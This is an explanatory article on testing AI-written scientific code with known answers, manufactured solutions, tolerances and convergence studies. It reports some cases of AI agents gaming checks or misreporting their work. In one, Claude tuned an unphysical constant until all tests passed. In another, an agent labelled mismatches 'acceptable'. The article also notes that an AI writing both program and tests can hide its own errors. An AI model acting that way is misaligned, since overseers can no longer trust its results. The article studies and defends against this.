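# Checking AI-written scientific code with known answers, manufactured solutions and simulated data

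## What it means to check a program by its answers

Scientists use computer programs to simulate physical systems and analyse data. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) cites estimates that more than 90% of researchers make or use software. Any of these programs may contain mistakes. People can look for them by reading the code line by line, or by running the program on an input about which they already know something, such as the correct output, and comparing the result with what they know. The second method requires them to understand the scientific problem but not the code, which matters more now that many scientists run AI-written code they have not read.

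### Verification and validation

The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) explains the basic distinction with a bowling ball dropped from a tower. A scientist wants to know how long the ball would take to fall 100 metres, but the tower is only 60 metres high, so a program has to calculate the time. The simplest model assumes that the ball accelerates at a constant rate g, so in t seconds it falls a distance h = ½gt². With g = 9.81 metres per second squared, a fall of 100 metres takes √(200/9.81), or 4.52 seconds.

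Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the problem its user meant it to solve. Here, arithmetic is enough to check the program's answer of 4.52. Validation means checking that this problem is the right description of the real world, and only measurement can show whether a real ball takes 4.52 seconds to fall. In the council's example, the scientist times drops from 10 to 50 metres, uses them to predict the time from 60 metres, and then drops the ball from 60 metres to test the prediction. The prediction holds up because air hardly slows a bowling ball at these speeds. A basketball would fall more slowly than the formula implies, even if the program calculated the formula correctly.

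Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, a paper on fluid simulation, uses an older pair of slogans for the same distinction: "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations". The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* points out that most dictionaries give "verification" and "validation" the same meaning. Roache wants verification finished before anyone compares the program with an experiment. An unverified program may disagree with the experiment because of a fault in either the code or the model, and it may agree only because two faults cancelled.

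An analysis can go wrong in the model, the code, the input data or the use of the output. With the falling ball, a scientist might ignore air resistance for a basketball (model), leave out the ½ (code), enter the height in feet (data), or trust the 100-metre prediction more than drops from 60 metres can justify (use). Real simulations can go wrong in many more ways. The National Research Council gives the example of an analyst who simulates an aluminium rod striking an aluminium plate. The analyst treats the metal as a compressible fluid, picks tables for its thermodynamic properties and chooses how fine a grid to use. Each choice can move the answer away from reality even if the code has no mistakes, and the council calls programming mistakes "the rule, not the exception" in code of any complexity.

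Verification deals with the code. Roache warns that users of a verified code can still set up the problem wrongly, build a faulty test case or misread the results, and that they face those risks again with every new application.

### Why a correct program misses the exact answer

Even a correct program often returns a slightly wrong answer, so comparing its output with the right answer is not simple.

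The largest of these in many simulations is discretisation error, the error that comes from replacing a continuous equation with a finite grid or time step. Suppose a program follows the falling ball in small steps of time. At each step it adds speed × step to the distance fallen, and then adds g × step to the speed. The ball in fact speeds up during the step, while the program uses the speed from the beginning of the step, so the computed distance comes out short. After 4 seconds the exact distance is 78.48 metres. The program gives:

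| Time step | Computed distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 76.52 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.01 s | 78.28 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.001 s | 78.46 m | 0.02 m |

The code has no mistake in any of the three rows, but none of the answers is accurate enough for a user who needs the distance to within a centimetre. This is why Roache insists that users of a verified code must estimate the numerical error for each calculation.

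Rounding error occurs because computers usually store a number to only about 16 significant digits. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, so a program that adds ten copies of 0.1 one at a time typically gets 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1. Such errors are mostly harmless, but they can build up over a long calculation, and they become serious when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

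Random sampling error affects programs that draw random numbers. Suppose a program simulates a stopwatch whose readings scatter around the true time with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, and averages N readings. The average will typically miss the true time by about 0.1/√N seconds, which is 0.01 seconds with 100 readings and 0.001 seconds with 10,000. Cutting this error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many readings.

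A tester therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the known answer that still counts as a pass. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the falling-ball program would fail at a tolerance of one millimetre, even though it is correct. If the tolerance were two metres, the program would pass even if someone had mistyped 9.81 as 9.71, because the answer would be only about one metre out.

### Running cleanly and looking right

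Many people check a program in a less demanding way. They see that it runs, and they see that the output looks reasonable.

Running without errors is weak evidence that a program is correct. The computer stops when it meets an instruction it cannot carry out, but it can carry out a wrong formula as easily as a right one. The falling-ball program still runs without the ½ in its formula, and language models can write whole simulations that run with the wrong physics. Roache does not even count a crash as a failure of verification, because a crash does not mislead the user, whereas a wrong number that looks like a result does.

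Judging by plausibility is better, since it would catch a ball that falls upwards. But *Is my code correct?* (2016), a post on computational physics, describes looking over the results as neither systematic nor reassuring. People may also look harder at results they dislike. Researchers writing on Stanford's reproducibility site describe a coding error of their own that inflated a value in the direction they expected. They raise the possibility of unintentional "bug-hacking", in which researchers find bugs more readily when the bugs contradict their hypothesis.

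Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,036 applicants for research posts at the World Bank, who took a data task as part of the selection process. The applicants first saw positive results from six real trials of teaching fitted to pupils' level. Most then said they expected a similar benefit from a new, hypothetical trial. The applicants received data from that trial for two states and had to estimate the effect in one state and then the other.

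The test-score column contained a trap, since it used 99 to mark a missing score, as the accompanying data dictionary stated. Applicants who removed the 99s would find an effect close to zero in both states, while those who left them in would find a harmful effect of about 0.16 standard deviations in one state and a benefit of about 0.15 in the other. The order of the states was random, so the first wrong answer could be either surprising or similar to the results of earlier trials.

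Among applicants who had shown that they could run a regression, 7.8% caught the error at the first question when it produced the expected benefit, and about one percentage point more caught it when it produced the unexpected harm. The researchers had planned this comparison, and on its own it is compatible with no effect (p = 0.61). After the experiment, they saw that the second question was also informative, because some applicants caught the error only there. Combining both questions gives a difference of 1.4 percentage points, an 18% increase over the baseline, with a two-sided p-value of 0.051. The one-sided test specified in their plan gives a p-value of 0.028.

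So the evidence for the bias is suggestive, and the effect is small in absolute terms. The experiment also recorded only who caught the error, and some participants may have looked for one without finding it. Better programmers caught it more often but showed no sign of being less prone to the bias. The low detection rate seems at least as important as the bias. The participants were competing for a job and had the data dictionary, yet more than nine in ten missed the error at the first question, even when the result contradicted what they had just read.

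### Where the known-answer test comes from

A tester who writes down the correct output before running the program leaves much less room for this bias. Scientists have long done so informally, but the term "known-answer test" comes from cryptography. In 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards began certifying devices that encrypted data under a new federal standard. The bureau ran each device on 291 cases, chosen to exercise every basic element of the algorithm, and compared the output with known results (Gait, 1977, *Validating the Correctness of Hardware Implementations of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*). The bureau called this validation, though in Roache's terms it was verification. *FIPS PUB 140-1*, a 1994 standard from the bureau's successor, NIST, requires cryptographic modules to run a "known-answer" test whenever they power up. *Modes of Operation Validation System (MOVS)* (Keller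 and Smid, 1998) traces its "Known Answer tests" back to the 1977 procedure.

Encryption is easy to check in that the output must match bit for bit, with no tolerance. But manufacturers knew the 291 cases, so one could have built a device that passed them and did nothing else correctly, a problem that has returned with AI. The bureau therefore added a run of four million rounds on pseudo-random inputs and compared each device with the bureau's own machine.

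### What changes when an AI wrote the code

There is more code, and people read less of it. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports a survey of software developers in which AI tools helped write up to 42% of the code they added to their projects. Although 96% of the developers did not fully trust such code to work correctly, fewer than half said they reviewed it before adding it. The survey comes from Sonar, a company that sells code review, and covers professional developers. Scientists may well differ, but The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding* describes a similar temptation in research, where the tools often write better code than an average amateur programmer would and make it easy to produce code that the researcher does not understand. *Scientific Software in the Age of Vibe Coding* (2026) argues that growing use of these tools will strain the existing means of keeping scientific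 software valid.

Roache holds that reading the code is neither necessary nor sufficient for verification in the strict sense, and that the tester should treat the code as a black box. He says an author's own reading "does not prove a thing". But he was writing about programs that solve differential equations, where refining the grid gives an unusually thorough test, and he allowed for odd exceptions, such as a hidden limit on some parameter that the tests never reach. A script that cleans survey data has no grid to refine. The National Research Council assumes that the code has been developed with good software engineering before verification starts. Someone who asks an AI for a script and runs it the same afternoon may have neither that engineering nor a test as thorough as grid refinement.

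More seriously, the same AI system may now write both the program and its tests. Suppose it leaves the ½ out of the falling-ball formula, then uses the same wrong formula to work out the expected answer for the test. Both give 156.96 metres after 4 seconds, so the test passes. A scientist who had calculated the answer independently would have expected 78.48 metres and seen the mistake. The expected answer therefore has to come from a source other than the AI system that wrote the program.

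### What the tester has to know beforehand

No set of tests can prove a complex program free of errors. According to the council, testing lets the tester make a statement about the program's correctness under the conditions tested. The range of conditions that the tests can cover depends on what the tester knows beforehand.

In a known-answer test, the tester compares the program's output with an answer they already know, such as the 78.48 metres an object falls from rest in 4 seconds without air resistance. This test needs the least setup, but known answers tend to belong to easy problems, and scientists write programs for problems whose answers they do not have.

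When an equation has no known exact solution, a tester can alter it so that it has one. For example, the ball's air resistance may be too complicated for any textbook formula to apply. The tester picks a convenient function, puts it into the equation, and finds that the two sides differ. Adding the difference to the equation as an extra term makes the chosen function an exact solution, called a manufactured solution, which the program should reproduce when given the altered equation. According to Sandia National Labs' *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), the method can identify any coding mistake that affects how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer.

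To check a program that analyses data, the tester needs to know how to simulate the data. For example, the tester sets g to 9.81, generates drop times with realistic stopwatch errors, and gives the program those times without the value of g. The program should estimate a value close to 9.81, and its reported uncertainty should match how far its estimates actually are from 9.81.

Sometimes the tester knows only a rule that the answers must satisfy. In the model without air, quadrupling the height must double the fall time, whatever the height and the value of g. A property-based test generates hundreds of heights and checks the rule on each, so the tester doesn't have to work out any fall times. But a wrong program can also pass, such as one that returns zero seconds for every height.

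## Comparing the program with an answer already known

A known-answer test uses a problem whose answer the tester can find without the program. The tester chooses the inputs, writes down the expected output and the tolerance (the largest difference they will accept), then runs the program and compares its output with the expected one. The tester has to set the tolerance before the run, because afterwards they could choose one large enough for the program to pass. If the difference is larger than the tolerance, the tester has to work out whether the fault lies in the program, the expected answer or the test.

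### Where known answers come from

A closed-form solution is a formula that gives the exact answer directly, as h = ½gt² does for the falling ball. The tester can evaluate it for any input, to as many digits as needed. Roache advises against exact solutions written as infinite series, since evaluating the series accurately is typically more trouble than running the program.

A limiting case turns a hard problem into an easy one. Suppose a program includes air resistance, so that the ball accelerates at g − kv², where v is its speed and k measures the drag. With k = 0, the ball must fall 78.48 metres in 4 seconds, as before. With k = 0.01 per metre and a long enough fall, drag balances gravity and the speed must settle at √(g/k), or 31.3 metres per second. If an AI had written kv instead of kv², the program would still pass the test with k = 0, but in the long fall the ball's speed would climb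 towards 981 metres per second.

Often no theory predicts what a script that cleans and summarises data should output, but the tester can make up a tiny dataset and work out the answer by hand. If 99 marks a missing score, as in Ferman and Finamor's experiment, a file with the scores 40, 50, 60 and 99 should give an average of 50. A script that treats 99 as a real score gives 62.25 instead. This check takes a few minutes, but it only works if the tester has read the data dictionary and thinks to include a 99.

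For standard statistics, NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* provide 58 datasets with certified answers for summary statistics, analysis of variance (which compares the averages of several groups), linear regression and nonlinear regression. NIST carried 500 digits through the calculations for all but nonlinear regression, so rounding could not affect those published values. The nonlinear answers are only the "best-available" ones, which at least two algorithms and software packages confirmed. In 2003 NIST added six datasets for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that explores a Bayesian model by drawing random values of its parameters. A scientist can run an AI-written regression script on these data in an afternoon. The answers are public, though, so an AI could have copied them into the code.

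An older, trusted program can supply answers for realistic, full-size inputs, which formulas and hand calculation rarely can. But matching it is weaker evidence than matching an exact solution, because both programs may contain the same mistake. This is especially likely when an AI has translated the old program into the new one.

### Choosing inputs that exercise the whole program

A test cannot reveal a fault in a part of the program that the chosen problem never uses. Roache warns that some early claims about the accuracy of commercial fluid codes rested on tests with this limitation. The developers compared their programs with textbook flows such as Couette flow, in which a fluid sits between two parallel plates and one plate slides. The fluid's speed rises steadily from zero at the fixed plate to the plate's own speed at the moving one, and does not change along the channel.

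The equations of fluid motion contain advection terms, which describe how a moving fluid carries its own momentum from place to place. These terms make most real flows hard to compute. In Couette flow they are zero, because the fluid arriving at any point has the same speed as the fluid it replaces. A program that omits these terms or gives them the wrong sign would therefore still match the textbook answer.

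The same thing can happen in a program of five lines. The sample variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average, and many textbooks give a formula that needs only one pass through the data:

s² = (Σx² − (Σx)²/n) / (n − 1)

For the numbers 4, 7, 13 and 16, the squares add up to 490 and the numbers to 40. The formula gives (490 − 1600/4)/3 = 30, which is correct. Adding the same constant to every number moves them all without spreading them out, so the variance must stay at 30. In double precision, the usual 16-digit format, the one-pass formula gives something else:

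| Added to each number | One-pass formula | Correct variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 million | 30 | 30 |
| 100 million | 29.33 | 30 |
| 1 billion | −170.67 | 30 |

In the last row, Σx² should be 4,000,000,080,000,000,490 and (Σx)²/n should be 4,000,000,080,000,000,400. Only the difference of 90 matters. But in double precision, numbers of this size can only be multiples of 512. The program computes a first number that ends in 000 and a second that ends in 512. It subtracts the second from the first, gets −512 instead of 90, and divides by 3.

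A variance can never be negative, so a user would probably notice the last row. The 29.33 is more dangerous because it looks plausible. Offsets this large occur in practice. Many computers record times as seconds since the start of 1970, now about 1.8 billion, so a script that calculates the spread of a few arrival times could run into this error. Calculating the average first and then adding up the squared distances from it gives 30 in every row.

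NIST's collection includes a dataset with certified answers that triggers this problem, and the makers of the statistics package Stata list it among their own tests. The dataset has 1,001 values with an average of exactly 10,000,000.2 and a standard deviation of exactly 0.1. The squared distances from the average add up to 10. The one-pass formula cannot get this answer because it subtracts two numbers so large that double precision can only store them in steps of 16.

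### Setting the tolerance

A deterministic program, one that uses no random numbers, should give practically the same output on every run. The tolerance for comparing that output with the known answer has to cover rounding error and, for simulations, discretisation error.

Rounding error is easiest to judge relative to the size of the answer. If the program returns c and the correct answer is t, the number of correct digits is roughly −log₁₀(|c − t|/|t|). Stata publishes these scores, capped at 15, for its own package on the NIST datasets. On the dataset with the standard deviation of 0.1, version 18 gets the average right to 15 digits and the standard deviation to 8.3. The standard deviation could hardly be more accurate, since double precision stores values near ten million in steps of roughly two billionths. Coefficient scores range from 6.4 to 15 across the linear regressions that it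 solved in full, and from 4.7 to 10.6 across the nonlinear ones.

The number of correct digits a test should require depends on how hard the data is. A tester can reasonably ask for ten digits on an easy dataset, where accepting four would let small mistakes through. But a good package would fail a ten-digit requirement on hard data.

Discretisation error is usually much larger, and a tester can sometimes predict it. After 4 seconds, the falling-ball program is short by 19.62 metres per second times the step. With a step of 0.01 seconds that is 0.196 metres, so a tolerance of 0.25 metres allows for the error and still catches the mistyped 9.71. With a step of 0.001 seconds and a tolerance of 0.025 metres, the program would fail even if the mistyped value were 9.80. Without a formula for the error, the tester can rerun the program with smaller steps and see how fast the error shrinks.

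Programs that use random numbers need a different approach, because even a correct one gives a different answer each time. Suppose an AI writes a function that draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tester averages 10,000 draws and compares the result with 0. If the function is correct, the typical gap between the two, called the standard error, is 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

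With a limit of two standard errors, or 0.02, a correct program would fail in about 5% of runs. In a set of 20 independent tests of this kind, at least one would fail about 60% of the time, and the tester would soon learn to ignore failures. With a limit of four standard errors, or 0.04, a correct program would fail only about 6 times in 100,000, and the set of 20 would give a false alarm about once in 800 runs.

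The wider limit also lets more faults through. If the function's true mean were 0.1, the average would land about ten standard errors from zero and almost always fail. A true mean of 0.04 would fail only half the time, and a true mean of 0.02 about 2% of the time. Drawing more numbers remedies this. With 160,000 draws, the standard error is 0.0025 and the limit is 0.01, so a true mean of 0.02 fails almost every time.

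Checking only the average can miss other faults. A function that drew numbers with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1 would almost always pass. The tester should also compare the standard deviation of the draws with 1. The standard error of that standard deviation is about 0.007 here, so the limit of four standard errors is 0.028, and a value of 1.1 clearly fails.

Programs that use random numbers normally accept a seed, a starting number that makes them produce the same sequence every time. Fixing the seed in advance makes the test repeatable, but trying seeds until one passes invalidates the test. After a failure, the tester can run the program again with a new seed and many more draws. A chance failure will almost certainly disappear, while a real fault will be easier to detect because the extra draws reduce the standard error but not the error caused by the fault.

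### When the answers disagree

The size of the difference often hints at the cause. An answer twice as large as expected suggests a missing ½, and one a thousand times too large suggests a confusion of units. If a program returns 22.5 for the variance of 4, 7, 13 and 16, it has divided by n instead of n − 1. This may not be a mistake, since both definitions are in use. Python's NumPy library divides by n unless the user asks otherwise, and R divides by n − 1. The tester has to decide which definition the analysis needs.

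Sometimes a program scores poorly because of the test data. On three of NIST's hardest datasets for analysis of variance, Stata gets only about four digits right, and its developers know of no double-precision package that has done better than 4.6. These datasets contain values such as 1,000,000,000,000.4, which the computer stores as roughly 1,000,000,000,000.40002, so the program analyses slightly different data from what NIST certified. When Stata's developers multiplied every value by ten, so that the computer could store them exactly, Stata got 15 digits right.

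If the expected answer and the test are both correct, the tester can shrink the input to the smallest one that still causes the failure, and ask the AI to make the program print its intermediate results. The tester can then compare these with a hand calculation or an older program to find where they differ, without reading the code.

### AI-written programs that scientists have tested this way

Fung (2026), in *A Reproducible Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks*, had an AI system produce the first version of an entire physics paper, including the programs, from a single prompt. Every case is checked against an exact solution, a manufactured solution or an independent calculation, or by a convergence study, which repeats the calculation on finer grids.

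One program calculates the energy levels of a quantum harmonic oscillator, a particle held in place by a spring-like force. In suitable units the exact levels are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. On the finest grid, with a spacing Δx of about 0.0133, the largest error among the first six levels was 0.000339. For this method, the expected discretisation error in level n, counting from zero, is about Δx²(2n² + 2n + 1)/32. This is also 0.000339 for the sixth level, where n = 5, so essentially all of the error comes from discretisation. The program passes convincingly, but this is a textbook problem that appears many times in AI systems' training data.

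*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a harder case. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had the company's model Claude write a program that predicts the statistical patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. The project was outside Mishra-Sharma's specialism, and an established program called CLASS supplied the known answers. The target was agreement within 0.1%, because CLASS and its main alternative, CAMB, typically agree with each other to about that level. This is a sensible way to choose a tolerance when the reference is approximate.

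After a few days, the new program agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its various outputs. For a while, Claude tested it at only one set of cosmological parameters, so the tests could miss many possible bugs. Mishra-Sharma does not consider the program ready for production because it still does not match CLASS acceptably in every regime.

Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, built on that program and kept a detailed record of the mistakes. Nguyen, a cosmologist, supervised Claude over 57 sessions as it wrote about 2,100 lines of code to predict how galaxies cluster, and compared the results with those of another established program, CLASS-PT. The largest errors in the finished program were 0.31% for the simplest group of curves and 1.43% for the hardest. The hardest curve passes through zero, where a tiny difference becomes a huge percentage error, so Nguyen measured its error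 against the curve's largest value.

Claude fixed ten of the 15 recorded issues on its own by comparing intermediate results with the reference. These included a grid with the wrong spacing and a table of numbers stored in the wrong order. Nguyen sped up two more fixes by noticing that some results were too large or too small. Comparisons of the curves' shapes had not revealed this, because multiplying a whole curve by a constant doesn't change its shape.

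The tests helped much less when the whole approach was wrong. Six of the curves had errors of 8% to 86%, and Claude spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, improving one curve while making another worse. The code assumed that a damping effect was the same in every direction, which is false for these curves. Once Nguyen pointed this out, Claude redesigned the calculation in one session and the errors fell to 1–2%.

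Two curves still failed. Claude multiplied one term by an adjustable number and searched for the value that gave the smallest errors, which was 0.27. Every test then passed, but 0.27 does not appear in CLASS-PT or follow from any physical theory, and Nguyen expected it to give wrong predictions for any other set of cosmological parameters. Nguyen asked Claude where the number came from, and a run with it set to zero showed that it was compensating for an error elsewhere. With the correct formula, all nine curves passed without any tuned number. An AI that can see the expected answers can fit the program to them, so it helps to withhold some of them.

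The widest range of cases is in a field report that OpenAI published in July 2026. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, collected eight case studies, mostly from biology, in which AI agents rewrote or improved scientific software. Six of them compared the new version with the old one as follows:

| Program | What it does | Agreement with the old version |
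|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | predicts which protein fragments immune cells can detect | all predictions within small tolerances, for 315 test cases |
| rustar-aligner | matches RNA sequences to a genome | 99.8% on 10,000 yeast sequences |
| RustQC | checks the quality of RNA data | numerically equivalent output |
| hifiasm | assembles genomes | quality score within 10⁻¹² on simulated data |
| bayesm | fits Bayesian models | averages within 0.25 posterior standard deviations |
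| HI.SIM | simulates DNA sequencing | identical to the last byte |

The contributors wrote up these projects after finishing them, so the table probably overstates how often such work succeeds. It is more useful as a record of the errors that comparison can find.

In rustar-aligner, one recurring mistake was writing "greater than or equal to" where the original program had "greater than", which changed the output only occasionally. Progress stalled at about 90% agreement because several bugs overlapped, and fixing any one made the tests worse. The team got past this by having the agent trace individual sequences through both programs until they diverged. More faults appeared when the team ran the program inside a complete analysis pipeline. One of them, in a field the main comparison had not covered, added 33 to every quality score and so doubled the reported average quality.

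The bayesm limit is 0.25 standard deviations of the posterior, the probability distribution of the parameters after seeing the data. This matches the earlier rule for random programs, four standard errors of the difference, when each program's output is equivalent to about 500 independent draws. For longer runs, the limit is looser than the rule, and a real bias could go undetected.

Two extensions to bayesm were faulty at first. In one, the averages of 11 of the 14 coefficients were outside the limit, even though its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original program. Correlation is unaffected by a constant shift or change of scale. The agent had replaced a rule that adapts to each coefficient with a single fixed number.

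The other extension, a new method of drawing from the posterior, took small steps for widely spread parameters and large steps for narrow ones, when it should have done the reverse. As with the variance formula, easy inputs hid the mistake. The method passed on models whose parameters all had similar spreads, because swapping the step sizes makes little difference there, but it failed on a model in which one parameter was about nine times as widely spread as the others.

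Agents can also draw the wrong conclusion from a failed test. In HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA data, a check on the balance between the two DNA strands failed because of how it sampled the data. The agents then changed the program, which was not at fault.

RustQC is the case closest to that of a scientist who does not read the code. Its developer, Philip Ewels, did not review it line by line and relied on comparing its output with that of the 15 tools it replaced. The first version took days, and removing the remaining differences took another month. The agent usually detected these differences but tended to call them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable", so Ewels never let it decide whether its own output was correct. An automated comparison with fixed reference files flagged every change in a value, column, header or filename. Real data from several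 organisms also exposed many special cases that small test files had missed.

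## Manufactured solutions for programs that solve differential equations

A differential equation relates a quantity to its rates of change. Scientists use such equations to model heat, fluids, chemical reactions and electric fields, but few of the equations they need to solve have exact solutions. A known-answer test therefore often has to use a simplified case, such as Couette flow, that leaves part of the program untested. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester avoids this by choosing the answer first and changing the problem to fit it.

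### Building a problem around its answer

Take a thin rod, one unit long, whose ends stay at temperature zero while something heats it along its length. Once the temperature u has settled, it satisfies

−D u″ = f

Here D measures how easily heat spreads, f is the heating at each point, and u″ is the second derivative of u along the rod, which measures how sharply the temperature curve bends. Suppose an AI has written a program that takes f and computes u. The tester can build a problem for it in four steps:

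1. Choose a smooth function for the answer, such as u = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle.
2. Put it through the equation. Differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so with D = 1 the left-hand side is π² sin(πx).
3. Set the heating equal to that result. The source term is f = π² sin(πx).
4. Run the program with this f and compare its output with sin(πx).

The rod's equation already has a place for a source term. Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid, does not:

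∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = α ∂²u/∂x²

The second term is the advection term, and α is the viscosity. The tester might choose u = A + sin(x − Ct), a wave that slides along at speed C. With B = x − Ct, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side is

Q = −C cos B + (A + sin B) cos B + α sin B

Adding Q to the right-hand side of the equation makes the wave an exact solution. The advection term, which was zero in Couette flow, is nonzero here, so a program with the wrong sign on that term would fail the test.

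The wave doesn't have to match the behavior of any real fluid, because this is verification, not validation. The program receives only the source term, the boundary conditions and, if the problem changes over time, the starting values. It still has to find the function itself, so the test isn't circular.

The derivatives for complicated equations can fill pages, so testers usually compute them with computer algebra software, as *Methods* suggests in the verification report for FESTIM, an open-source simulation program.

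In 1984, Roache and his colleague Steinberg used the method to check long Fortran programs written by computer algebra software. One program had about 1,800 dense lines, far too many to check by reading. A scientist with an AI-written solver faces much the same problem.

### Measuring how fast the error shrinks

A single comparison with sin(πx) would be an ordinary known-answer test. The method becomes much more powerful when the tester repeats the comparison on finer grids. If the grid points are a distance h apart, the discretisation error of a correct program is roughly C·hᵖ once h is small. The constant C depends on the problem, while p, the order of accuracy, depends on the numerical scheme. The rod program uses central differences, which replace u″ at each point with

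(value on the left − 2 × value here + value on the right) / h²

This scheme has order 2, so halving h should cut the error to a quarter. To measure the order, the tester runs the program on two grids, with errors E₁ on the coarser and E₂ on the finer. If the coarser spacing is r times the finer one, then E₁/E₂ = rᵖ, and taking logarithms gives the observed order:

p = log(E₁/E₂) / log(r)

The table gives the errors for a correct program and for one in which the AI mistakenly set D to 1.01. Both programs use the source term for D = 1.

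| Cells | Error with D = 1 | Error with D = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83% | 0.17% |
| 20 | 0.21% | 0.79% |
| 40 | 0.051% | 0.94% |

For the correct program, p is 2.0 between each pair of grids. The faulty program has a smaller error on the coarse grid because two errors nearly cancel. The coarse grid makes the temperature 0.83% too high, while the extra 1% in D lets heat escape too easily and makes it 0.99% too low. On finer grids the first error shrinks towards zero, so the total error rises towards 0.99%.

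A tester with a tolerance of 1% would therefore pass the faulty program on all three grids, and on any finer one. The program would also pass another common check, self-convergence, in which the tester has no exact answer and compares the program's results on different grids. The faulty program gives 0.9983, 0.9921 and 0.9906 for the temperature in the middle of the rod. The first two differ by 0.0061 and the last two by 0.0015, a ratio of four, which again gives the expected order of 2 even though the program is converging to the wrong answer.

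Comparing the same results with the exact answer exposes the fault. The error grows as the grid gets finer, and the observed order is −2.2 between the first two grids and −0.3 between the last two. With further refinement the error would stop changing, so the observed order would approach zero.

The tester has to derive the source term from the equation as the scientist wrote it down, because a source term based on the code can hide a fault. Suppose the tester asks the AI to derive it, and the AI reads D from its own code. The source term becomes 1.01π² sin(πx), and the faulty program now returns errors of 0.83%, 0.21% and 0.051%, exactly the same as the correct program's, so the test misses the fault. Even with a source term derived from the scientist's equation, the test cannot show whether the scientist chose the right equation.

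### Choosing the function

The function should make every term in the equation non-zero. For example, some two-dimensional equations contain a mixed derivative, ∂²u/∂x∂y, which is zero for any function that is the sum of a function of x and a function of y. The terms should also be roughly similar in size. If α in Burgers' equation is 0.001, the viscosity term may be so small that a mistake in it hardly changes the answer, so the tester should set α closer to 1 for the test.

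A manufactured solution can also be too simple. Central differences give the exact second derivative of any cubic polynomial, so with u = x³ the rod program would have no discretisation error on any grid, and the tester could not measure its order of accuracy.

The function sin(πx) is convenient for explaining the method but is not a good choice for a real test. It is symmetric about the middle of the rod, so a program that stored the temperatures in reverse order would pass. It is also zero at both ends, so a program that ignored the user's end temperatures and always used zero would also pass.

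It can hide a less obvious mistake too. Suppose the scientist sets the temperature at the left end of the rod but the temperature gradient at the right end. The AI calculates that gradient from the last two grid points, as their difference divided by h. This is only a first-order approximation, although the rest of the program is second-order. The errors at the right end, as a percentage of the function's largest value, are:

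| Cells | Error with u = sin(πx) | Error with u = eˣ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.59% | 4.86% |
| 20 | 0.65% | 2.47% |
| 40 | 0.16% | 1.24% |
| Observed order | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The two-point difference differs from the true gradient by about ½h·u″. For sin(πx), u″ is zero at the end of the rod, so the mistake has almost no effect. For eˣ, u″ is not zero there, and the error from this one point spreads along the rod and lowers the order everywhere.

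Testing each type of boundary condition takes a separate run, but the tester can use the same function in all of them. The tester calculates the function's value, its gradient or a combination of the two at the boundary, depending on the type of condition, and gives the result to the program.

### Judging the observed order

Many schemes have different orders in space and time. Suppose the error is h² + Δt, where h is the grid spacing and Δt is the time step, so the scheme is second-order in space and first-order in time. If h and Δt both start at 0.1 and the tester halves them twice, the errors are 0.11, 0.0525 and 0.0256. The observed order is about 1, and it would also be 1 if a mistake had made the spatial part first-order. The tester should instead divide the time step by four whenever the grid spacing halves. Starting from h = 0.1 and Δt = 0.01, the errors are then 0.02, 0.005 and 0.00125,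 and the observed order is 2. A mistake that lowered the order of either part would now lower the observed order. In general, if the scheme has order p in space and q in time, the tester should divide the time step by r to the power p/q when dividing the grid spacing by r.

Nishikawa (2023) shows that using an extremely small time step to make its error negligible can prevent the tester from seeing the correct spatial order, even if the step shrinks along with the grid. The tester may then search for a coding mistake that does not exist. Anyone who gets a low order this way should try a larger time step before asking an AI to change the program.

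Many programs solve their grid equations iteratively, improving a guess until it stops changing much. Stopping too early can cause the same kind of false alarm. If the rod program stopped with a remaining error of 0.1%, that error would hide the finest grid's 0.051% error, and the observed order would be wrong. The tester can exclude this problem by tightening the stopping rule and checking that p stays the same. The default stopping rules in commercial fluid programs are often far too loose for this test.

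Real results are rarely as tidy as those for the rod. Yang (2026), in *Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer*, tested the parts of a program that designs cooling structures. The observed orders ranged from 0.81 to 3.63:

| Part of the program | Expected order | Observed order |
|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction | 2 | 2.00 |
| Heat carried by a flow | 1 | 0.81 |
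| Slow flow through a channel | 2 | 2.00 |
| Filter that smooths the design | none given | 3.63 |

Yang considers an observed order p of 0.81 consistent with a first-order scheme, which is plausible. A first-order error often comes with a smaller second-order error, which can have the opposite sign. If it does, and is 22% as large as the first-order error on the coarser of two grids, halving the grid spacing gives a p of 0.81. Two further halvings give 0.91 and 0.96. But Yang fitted a single slope to all the grids, so it is unclear whether p is rising towards 1 or has settled at 0.81. Reporting p for each pair of successive grids would distinguish the two cases.

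An order that is too high needs an explanation as much as one that is too low. Yang describes the 3.63 as an empirical fit, but it probably has a simple explanation. The filter averages the design over a radius that the paper defines as a number of grid cells. If the test followed this convention, halving the grid spacing also halved the radius. The filter's error depends on the square of both, so it would fall by a factor of up to 16 instead of 4. For a cosine in each direction, a radius of two cells and grids of 8, 16, 32 and 64 cells per side, this predicts a fitted order of 3.63 and an error of 3.80 × 10⁻⁶ on the finest grid, exactly the figures Yang reports. The code may well be correct, but the test was solving a slightly different equation on each grid.

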